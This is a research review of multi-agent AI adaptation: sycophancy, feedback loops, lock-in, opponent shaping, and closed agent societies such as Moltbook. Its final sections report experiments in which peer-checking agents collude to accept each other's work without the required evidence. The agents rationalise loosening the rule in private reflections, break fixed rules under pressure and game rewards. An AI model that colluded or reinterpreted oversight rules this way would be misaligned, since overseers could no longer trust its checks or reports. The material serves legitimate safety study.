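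Several rounds of pressure within a single conversation can have a similar effect. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to users' medical claims in 1.99% of single-turn tests and 8.69% of multi-turn tests when the user offered no evidence. When the user offered several fake sources, the single-turn rate rose to 3.08% but the multi-turn rate fell to 5.67%, so more pressure doesn't always produce more agreement. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that models moved to a simulated user's side in 44.0% of five-turn conversations in which that user took a side.

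Changing an answer isn't always a fault, though. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier tests for counting justified changes of mind, or even warranted sympathy, as sycophancy. Similarly, an agent that ignored everything it remembered about a user would be less sycophantic but also less useful, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can ignore, limit, update or use a stored memory as the situation requires.

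### People who take on a model's bias

Models also influence people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which people who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The increase was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

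Glickman and Sharot give two reasons for the larger effect. The first is that AI systems tend to amplify the biases in their data. For example, suppose people call 55 of 100 ambiguous faces sad and 45 happy. A program that can't tell these faces apart and is trained to match as many labels as possible will call all 100 sad.

The second reason is how people see AI. In a comparison described by The Debrief, a science news site, participants were less influenced when they were told that the judgements came from a person. Accurate AI systems improved people's judgements, so people seem to learn from AI whether it is right or wrong. The experiments measured changes in people, but not the other half of the loop, in which the AI learns again from the people it has influenced.

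Some of these changes outlast the conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. It also cites an experiment in which people's confidence moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions alone.

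People's reactions to sycophancy could also reinforce it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. If a company trained its model on those preferences, it would reward sycophantic answers.

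### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends this loop to whole populations. The hypothesis is that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population settles on false beliefs that are hard to change. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and real usage data, which differ greatly in how much they can establish.

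The mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ users, who all estimate the same unknown number from noisy measurements. Let $p$ be the confidence that a participant's own measurements justify, $q_A$ the AI's total confidence and $q_U$ a user's. The AI gives each user's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and users give the AI's belief a weight $\lambda_2$. At each step,

$$q_A \leftarrow p + (N-1)\lambda_1 q_U, \qquad q_U \leftarrow p + \lambda_2 q_A$$

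Users mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own beliefs. Each pass from the users to the AI and back multiplies confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, this confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything learned later. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

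That threshold looks easy to cross because the model has the AI add up its users' confidence as if each were an independent witness. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI did the same and averaged its users' confidence, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the product would be $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's belief more than their own, however many users there were. The theorem also shows only that the group won't reach exactly the right number. It doesn't give the size of the error, and a small permanent error may not matter.

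In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on four topics, such as population decline, from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a combined view, which the people used to update their own. Opinions converged on all four topics, as expected when everyone repeatedly consults one trusted source and nobody receives new evidence. The more interesting result is that they converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, instead of in the middle. But the same small model played every participant, so the result may reflect how that model combines opinions.

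The usage data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Over time, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, so support for the hypothesis is mixed.

They also checked whether the trend in variety turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test, but other measures gave less consistent results. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing, all six estimates showed less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

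A new version changes many things, including what the model does well and what it refuses. Any of these changes may have led people to make different requests, even if the model hadn't absorbed and repeated their beliefs. The data also record what people typed, which is a poor record of what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. For now, lock-in is mathematically possible under certain assumptions, but the usage data don't show that it is happening.

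### Experiments that measure both sides

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) recorded the opinions of both people and a chatbot before and after they talked. The chatbot moved substantially towards the person's position, and much more than the person moved towards the chatbot's. Both moved more when the chatbot was given personal information about the person. This is direct evidence of mutual influence, but only within one conversation. Unless the chatbot stores something from the exchange or its developer trains on it, the chatbot will start the next conversation with its original opinion, while the person may keep a new one.

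A model that agrees with people may also make its own arguments easier to accept. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) recorded sycophancy and opinion change in spoken conversations where the AI either argued for a position or took no side. Sycophancy made people feel more aligned with the AI, especially when the AI argued for a position. People's ratings of how persuasive the AI was did not match the measured changes in their opinions. Glickman and Sharot's participants also misjudged an AI's influence on them, underestimating it.

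*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) followed influence from message to message in conversations about false beliefs. People tended to shift what the chatbot wrote more sharply at first, but the chatbot's influence lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on the person remained detectable for nine of the person's messages, and the person's effect on the chatbot for four of the chatbot's. The figures come from a statistical model fitted to existing conversations, so something else, such as a worsening illness, could have changed both what the person wrote and how the chatbot replied.

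Adaptation over weeks or months is harder to measure. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. Perceived competence and closeness grew in every condition, so personalisation can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also can't establish whether feeling closer led people to disclose more or the reverse. Researchers could measure how much the chatbot's continued learning about a person changes that person's behaviour by stopping its memory from updating for a random subset of users.

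## Theory and small games on agents that adapt to one another

Researchers can stop an agent from learning by freezing its memory or weights, which they can't do with a person. This lets them compare small games in which one agent learns and its partner stays fixed with games in which both learn at the same time.

### Two memories that depend on each other

As in the opening section, agents A and B each update a memory after every round. The joint record of a round on task $g$ depends on both memories:

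$$\tau_t \sim P(\cdot \mid g, m^A_t, m^B_t)$$

After two rounds, A is therefore partly learning from the effects of its own earlier notes. In Han and colleagues' group version, all agents read a shared history of everyone's choices and rewards, so a single success can affect every agent in the next round.

Let $J_A(m^A, m^B)$ be A's expected score. If A's memory changes to $n^A$ and B's to $n^B$, A's score changes by

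$$\big[J_A(n^A, m^B) - J_A(m^A, m^B)\big] + \big[J_A(n^A, n^B) - J_A(n^A, m^B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from A's own learning while B stays the same, and an experiment with a fixed partner measures only this gain. The second is the effect of B's learning on A.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the two can conflict. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. When both are cooperating, A learns that it would earn one more point by defecting, so the first bracket is +1. But if B learns the same lesson, A's payoff falls from 4 to 1, so the second bracket is −3. Both agents end up 2 points worse off, even though A's note was correct about B's old behaviour.

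### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it, like the two agents who kept swapping doors in the opening section. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making any other worse off. Mutual defection is a conflict in this sense, even if no agent is hostile. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between sellers who are supposed to compete.

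Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two GPT-3.5 models trained on different driving conventions. One learned to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The training would have helped each model among drivers who shared its convention, but it made this pair much worse at coordinating.

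Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that clash with the result people want.

One cause of conflict is selection, in which some agents or strategies are copied and others are dropped. Suppose a share $x$ of a large population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and agents meet at random. A cooperator earns $3x$ on average, and a defector earns $4x + (1-x) = 1 + 3x$. Defectors always earn one point more, so if operators copy the memories of the highest-scoring agents, defection spreads. The population's average score is $1 + 2x$, which falls from 3 to 1 as cooperation disappears.

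Repeated games can turn out differently because agents can punish a defection later. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents passed successful strategies to later generations. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined. The same selection process can therefore affect models differently.

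Groups can also become unstable when each agent reacts to the others. Suppose one seller's program sets its price 1% below a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 25% above the first seller's. Each rule could make sense if the other price were fixed, but together they multiply both prices by about 1.24 every round. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed for about $24 million.

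Other groups cycle, as the predator and prey did. Some become chaotic, meaning a tiny difference at the start can lead to completely different behaviour later. In theoretical studies, chaos becomes more common as the number of learners grows, but in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of it among the most advanced AI systems. A small change can also shift a whole group from one stable pattern to another.

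### A tipping point among eight agents

Han and colleagues used a game with such a tipping point. Eight agents choose at the same time whether to collude, and collusion succeeds if at least four do. Success multiplies each colluder's capital by 1.2, and failure multiplies it by 0.8. Agents that abstain keep what they have.

An agent that colludes needs at least three of the other seven to join. If $s$ is the probability of that, colluding increases its expected capital when

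$$1.2s + 0.8(1-s) > 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If each of the others joins independently with probability $q$, then

$$s = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{7}{k} q^k (1-q)^{7-k}$$

This is above one-half when $q$ is above about 36%. Colluding can therefore be worthwhile even if an agent expects that each of the others will probably abstain. Han and colleagues also varied the number of colluders needed, which changes the tipping point considerably.

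| Colluders needed, out of 8 | Colluding pays if each other agent joins with probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

These figures are for agents that want the highest expected capital after one round. Over many rounds, agents should be more cautious, because a success followed by a failure leaves only 96% of the original capital. Capital grows in the long run only if $s$ exceeds about 55%, which requires $q$ above about 39% in the four-colluder game.

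Copies of one model that read the same history may not choose independently either. If the other seven always make the same choice, then $s = q$, and the tipping point is 50% however many colluders are needed. Compared with independent choices, this makes collusion less attractive when only two agents are needed, but much more attractive when all eight are.

Whether a failed attempt at collusion ends it or leads every agent to collude depends on how the agents learn. Suppose three of eight agents collude and fail. If everyone copies the most successful choice, collusion stops, because the abstainers did better. But suppose each agent instead responds to what the others just did. Each of the five abstainers sees three colluders and joins to make a fourth, while the three colluders each see only two others and leave. The next round has five colluders, which is enough to succeed, and after that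 all eight collude.

Han and colleagues present one run with Qwen3-8B after the model was trained against collusion. Five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Before the second round, two agents that had abstained cited the first round's result. This fits the tipping account, but we can't tell from a single run how often tipping happens. The section on markets and groups gives the measured collusion rates.

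The payoffs do not represent harm to anyone, so the same calculation would apply to eight agents deciding whether to adopt a useful data format that works only if enough of them use it. The behaviour counts as collusion only if it breaks a rule or harms people outside the group.

### Steering how another agent learns

An agent that plays against a learner can also influence how the learner adapts, which researchers call opponent shaping. For example, a shaper may give up points early so that its opponent learns a habit that benefits the shaper later.

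Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Both copies learned through changes to their weights. The ordinary learner saw only the last round and updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes, updated after five of these 20-round blocks, and was rewarded for its total score across all five. It could therefore learn how its choices affected several of its opponent's updates.

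They used four games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but both lose badly if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts a hare gets a smaller, guaranteed reward. The fourth game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they also ran in a modified version. The table gives average points per round after training.

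| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In both this game and Matching Pennies, the opponent did worse by learning than it would have by following a simple fixed rule. Always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1 point per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and choosing at random would have given it an average of zero in Matching Pennies.

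Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current block of play was not enough for it to shape its opponent, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. Because the scores in the table come from games played after training, they don't show whether an opponent that kept learning would eventually stop cooperating.

The same method produced cooperation in Stag Hunt. Two ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper consistently settled on hunting stag. The shaper needed no special motive to help, because cooperation also gave it the most points.

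The Prisoner's Dilemma required changing the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. Its opponent kept the original payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points. The shaper would then do best by always cooperating, so its opponent would do best to exploit it by defecting.

These experiments used one small model that chose between two symbols and could not talk to its opponent. Larger agents might negotiate, make threats or notice what the shaper was doing. Agents that learn from notes might also react differently, since a note can change behaviour in the next round without training.

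### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied agents that adapt to a partner within a single game as well as through training. The agents were small sequence models, not language models, trained to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They played half of their training games against another learner and the rest against simple programs, each of which chose its moves at random according to its own fixed probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

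Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the varied partners, the agents ended up defecting. They also defected when told who or what they were playing, which suggests that having to infer a partner's strategy was important for cooperation.

Weis and colleagues attribute this to extortion, in which one player makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate but keeps more than an equal share of the points. To test this, they first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to adapt to each one during a game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the first agent's adaptation. Finally, they paired two agents that had learned extortion. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first during the game and then through training.

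Adaptability made the frozen agent easy to exploit, but when both agents could adapt and extort, neither kept a one-sided advantage. The staged tests support this explanation better than the final cooperation rate alone would. Weis and colleagues suggest that the result could extend to large language models, which also adapt to their input and train on varied behaviour, but did not test any. Learning to cooperate would also be unwelcome between two sellers that ought to compete, since it could lead them to collude.

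### The argument that closed societies must become unsafe

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that a society of agents can't keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

Their definition of safety starts from an ideal distribution $\pi^*$, which gives every possible output the probability it should have under human standards. Nobody can write this distribution down, so it is a theoretical reference. If $P_t$ is the distribution from which the society learns in round $t$, its distance from the ideal is

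$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

The distance is zero if the distributions are identical. It becomes large if the society hardly ever produces something that the ideal distribution produces often.

In each round, the agents generate $N$ outputs and may filter them using only what the society already contains. Each agent then trains to make those outputs more likely. The society is isolated if it receives no new information about human standards, meaning that its next state $\Theta_{t+1}$ depends on $\pi^*$ only through its current state $\Theta_t$.

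It follows that the society's information about those standards can't increase:

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

This step is sound if $\pi^*$ is treated as uncertain, but it allows the information to stay the same. It also concerns what the agents know, which may differ from what they do. An agent that recognises every harmful request but still carries it out may know as much about human standards as one that refuses.

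The next step, about rare outputs, is also correct. If a kind of output has probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from all $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$. Something that appears once in 1,000 outputs on average will be missing from a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time. The agents may therefore get no direct practice at some rare kinds of safe behaviour.

Wang and colleagues then assume that such behaviour declines if nothing similar appears in the sample. For a set of outputs $A$, its expected probability in the next round is at most

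$$(1-\eta)P_t(A) + r_N$$

where $\eta$ is a positive rate of decline and $r_N$ is a remainder. The decline is therefore a premise, not something they prove. Whether it is realistic depends on what counts as similar. Practice at refusing one kind of fraud might help an agent refuse another kind that it hasn't seen for many rounds.

Sampling alone doesn't favour unsafe behaviour. If agents reproduce exactly the frequencies in each sample and use no filter, every kind of output keeps its share on average, but a kind that disappears never returns. Rare unsafe outputs can be lost this way as easily as rare safe ones. If 99% of outputs were safe at the start, there would be a 99% chance that only safe outputs eventually remained.

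Such a society would still lose most of its variety, which Wang and colleagues' measure would count as a loss of safety. Their theorem explicitly allows the distance from the ideal to grow either because unsafe outputs become more common or because safe ones become less varied. An agent that gave the same harmless answer to everything would be useless and far from the ideal distribution, but it wouldn't be dangerous.

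The theorem also starts with a society that has already drifted. It assumes that some safe behaviour has substantial probability in the ideal distribution, but that the society almost never produces anything like it. The theorem may describe how an existing problem gets worse, but it doesn't show that every society will drift that far. Its corollary is only that isolated evolution "typically" reduces safety, which is much weaker than the abstract's claim that the three conditions are impossible to combine, or the subtitle's claim that safety is "always vanishing".

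One possible counterexample is a society that starts with an accurate safety filter and never changes it. The filter could remove unsafe outputs in every round without receiving anything new from outside. It might miss new kinds of harm, but the proof doesn't show that it must fail.

Wang and colleagues also compare the loss of safety to the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy, a measure of disorder, can't fall in an isolated system. That law doesn't apply to the variety of a model's outputs, which can fall during training. Their own examples include agents that lose variety by repeating one phrase.

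### Closed-loop runs and Moltbook

Wang and colleagues also ran two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both trained on the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers tested the agents on 817 questions about common misconceptions and on 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack designed to get past refusals for the latter.

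Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the system that changed the weights, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system with stored summaries lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have repeated and reinforced factual errors.

This is evidence that safety can decline in closed loops, but showing that isolation causes the decline would require a comparison with the same systems under outside correction. The attack also already worked well before the agents had evolved, with a starting score of 3.6. The theorem describes agents that retrain on their own outputs, so it doesn't directly cover the system that stored summaries.

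The Moltbook observations are weaker evidence. In one thread, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. In others, they supported a call for AI autonomy, added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, or discussed a compressed language for machines. Wang and colleagues chose these cases without measuring how common they were or how the same agents had behaved earlier. Agents that elaborate on an invented religion may also be role-playing rather than losing track of reality.

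Some of the cases don't fit their labels. Wang and colleagues describe a conversation about a leaked access key as a "collusion attack", although the agents that replied warned others not to use the key and recommended replacing it. In another case, a user called on AIs to overthrow humanity, and a bot repeatedly answered with the same irrelevant praise for the user's "architecture". The bot was clearly malfunctioning, but it didn't help with the request. Moltbook also isn't a clean test of isolation if users can post such prompts.

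### Correction from outside

Wang and colleagues recommend having people review the agents' outputs and adding reliable new data. Either measure ends the society's isolation, so its information about human standards can increase. They also suggest filtering outputs with fixed rules, restoring an earlier version, deleting old memories and making outputs more random. More randomness could restore some variety, but it gives the agents no information about what is safe. Restoring an earlier version could work even in an isolated society, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the decline is irreversible.

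Even with some outside correction, agents may still lose too many of their safe habits. As a rough illustration, suppose agents lose 2% of their safe habits in each round, while outside correction restores 8% of the missing ones. As with repeated self-correction, the proportion of safe habits settles where losses and repairs balance, here at 80%. To stay at 99%, the agents would need a repair rate 99 times the loss rate.

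The outside information also has to be about safety. Zhao and colleagues' web agents got feedback from the sites they used, but still became more willing or able to carry out harmful requests. Another agent could correct this, but only if it has a reason to check the work honestly.

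## Experiments with two agents that check each other's work

Two agents that review each other's work can both earn more reward by approving it without checking. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied this using a game in which an agent that follows the checking rule usually loses reward. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) then used the game to find out what keeps the behaviour going. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train agents that follow the rule.

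### The game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember everything from earlier ones. In each episode they get separate tasks, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug or finding something in a database. An agent's tool calls and their results form its raw log. After finishing their tasks, the agents exchange messages, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work.

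An agent must reject unless it has received its partner's complete log, with nothing omitted, changed or summarised. In the restricted version of the game, each agent can send five messages of up to 200 characters, or about 1,000 characters in total, while a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule always rejects.

An agent gets 10 points if it correctly judges whether its partner's answer is right, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's own answer. It is instructed to maximise total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". After each episode, the agent sees its reward and whether each verdict was right. It then writes a private reflection on why it earned that reward, which stays in its memory.

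Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. This happened at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents agree to this openly, as when one of Cahyono's Gemini agents wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". More often, an agent privately loosens its own reading of the rule. Only nine of the 45 colluding pairs that Cahyono analysed began with an explicit agreement. "Collusion" here therefore includes pairs in which each agent separately stopped following the rule without proposing it to the other.

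The 93.6% figure includes runs in which only one of the ten episodes was collusive. Luo and colleagues calculated the per-episode rate of collusion from ten of the published runs for each model.

| Model | Collusive episodes | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
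| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

### Why accepting pays

Suppose an agent hasn't received the log, and its partner's answer is correct with probability $p$. The expected reward from its own verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accept}] = 10p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{reject}] = 10(1-p)$$

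Accepting scores more points on average whenever $p$ is above one-half. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting scored an average of 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. The incentive to break the rule grows as agents get better at their tasks, because a rejected answer is then more likely to be correct.

Each verdict affects both agents' scores. At $p = 0.87$, each agent expects 2.6 points per episode if both reject, 10 if only one accepts, and 17.4 if both accept. In the previous section's game with eight agents, collusion was worthwhile only if enough others joined. Here an agent gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever its partner does, so it doesn't need to make an agreement with its partner or trust it. That may be why so few pairs made an agreement.

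The incentive alone doesn't determine whether a model colludes, though. Gemma 4 31B solved more of its tasks than Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its incentive was at least as strong, but it colluded in 14% of episodes, compared with 85% for Gemini.

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Luo and colleagues considered a reward of $+1$ for accepting correct work and $-(1+\lambda)$ for accepting wrong work, where $\lambda$ is the extra penalty. Rejecting earns $-1$ if the work was correct and $+1$ if it was wrong. Without the log, accepting still pays more when

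$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

To make rejection worthwhile, the extra penalty must exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at $p = 0.95$, and 196 at $p = 0.99$. A penalty that works for one pair of agents could therefore fail once better models replace them.

### Reflections that loosen the rule

In one of Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, an agent went from following the rule to breaking it. In the second episode, the agent rejected Bob's work because it had no log. Bob's answer was correct, so the feedback listed the rejection as a wrong verdict. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the log was "impossible to transmit". It decided to interpret the requirement for a complete log as "needing sufficient evidence" and to accept Bob's answer in future if it matched its own findings.

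In the third episode, Bob reported that his function had a bug. The agent acknowledged that it had not received the log, but accepted his answer because "bug" was a valid response for that kind of task and because the game had marked its earlier rejections wrong. Such tasks have only two possible answers, "bug" and "no bug", so giving a valid one was no evidence that Bob was right.

The feedback in this example was accurate, since Bob's earlier answer had been correct. But the rule was about evidence, and the agent lowered its own standard of proof because of feedback about the answer.

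In the published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents had written such a reflection before their first unsupported acceptance. The table shows how often agents that were still rejecting accepted in their next verdict.

| Model | After a reflection that loosened the rule | After any other reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 0% |

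These rates make reflections a good warning sign, but they don't prove that the reflections caused the acceptances. The agent also remembers the feedback, and a reflection may only record a change that the feedback would have produced anyway. A direct test would include some agents that never write reflections.

Agents can also reinterpret rules without writing notes between attempts. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes tests in which an agent's goal conflicted with a fixed rule, such as a ban on flights when only a flight could meet the trip's deadline. The paper reports that agents broke the rule to reach the goal, and that compliance declined faster in models with stronger reasoning because they built arguments to justify the violation. An agent's private reflection may therefore be one of several places where it writes such arguments.

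Earlier work had already shown that reflecting on reward can lead a model to game its task. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a model saw its reward and reflected on how to do better within the same conversation. GPT-4o-mini found a new way to game the task after a single reflection, although the paper describes that example as cherry-picked. In the peer-checking game, reflection leads to a similar result, but the agent doesn't have to search for a trick because the feedback already favours the forbidden verdict.

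### What keeps collusion going

Cahyono tested what happens after collusion has formed. The experiment used only the code-checking tasks and allowed each agent two messages per episode. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs when both agents had accepted for the second time. Cahyono then started several runs from each saved history, changing one factor in each, so the comparisons do not depend on how a particular pair's collusion began.

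The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. In the rows for deleted memory, the reward was also stopped without notice.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
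| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Messages between agents deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes, so the reward seems necessary to start collusion. Collusion did not end when the rewards stopped, however. One Gemini agent recalled that strict adherence had led to failure and wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", but then accepted.

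Cahyono cut some histories off before collusion had begun, when most of the recorded verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents' first verdict was then to accept in 88 of 90 cases, so they were not simply repeating their last action. Their habit of accepting was more persistent than their habit of rejecting, since it continued after the reward that had produced it was gone.

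The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but this doesn't show that the agents ignored their reward. The penalty took 10 points from an agent that accepted without the log. If agents were right 87% of the time here too, the expected rewards per episode were as follows.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 7.4 | 0 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which accepting is the cooperative choice. Two agents that already accept each other's work can therefore keep doing so and still earn almost three times as much as a pair that follows the rule. A larger penalty would remove that advantage. The audit message, which named the broken rule, had a much stronger effect on GPT-6-Luna than the penalty alone, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes.

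### A new partner

Cahyono also deleted the memory of one agent in each pair, replacing it with a fresh agent under the same name. With the reward stopped, no pair colluded again, because the newcomer never accepted without the log. The agent that kept its memory still did so in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, so an operator who looked only for mutual acceptance would wrongly conclude that replacing one agent had worked. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference, and they never mentioned it in the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

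When the reward continued, collusion often returned. The table shows how many pairs accepted each other's work at least twice within five episodes.

| Model | One agent kept its memory | Both agents started fresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

A replacement from a different model family didn't prevent this either. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

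Part of this effect would occur even if the agents didn't influence each other, because a pair in which one agent already accepts colludes as soon as the other learns to, while a fresh pair has to wait for both. The newcomer's acceptance rate rose clearly only with Gemini, from 22% in fresh pairs to 49% beside an agent that already accepted. With GPT-6-Luna it rose from 31% to 40%, which could be chance, and with DeepSeek it was 79% in both cases.

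### Deleting memory

Deleting all memory ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only one kind of text often didn't. Deleting private reflections had little effect on any of the models, so reflections may start the collusion without sustaining it.

By the time a pair was colluding, the lesson was stored in several places. An agent's reason for an earlier verdict might say that a summary was enough, and its messages might show that both agents had treated summaries as enough. With GPT-6-Luna, deleting the reasons left collusion at 26%, and deleting the reflections as well reduced it to 3%, so the reflections apparently still contained some of the lesson. As with the refund note described earlier, deleting the note that first loosened a rule may not undo its effect, because other stored text can preserve it.

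A small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs suggests that collusion continued after the reward stopped mainly because the agents remembered the rewarded episodes. Pairs that remembered everything colluded in 72% of the ten episodes after the reward stopped. Pairs that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and in none of the next five, when they no longer remembered any rewarded episodes. Remembering episodes in which they had colluded without a reward was not enough to sustain the collusion.

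### Making the rule possible to satisfy

In another test, Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and gave Alice faulty work by Bob to judge. Colluding agents accepted none of the 45 faulty pieces with GPT-6-Luna or DeepSeek and two of 45 with Gemini, while agents with no memory accepted none. Colluding agents could evidently still use a complete log to reject bad work, even though they had begun to accept work that lacked one.

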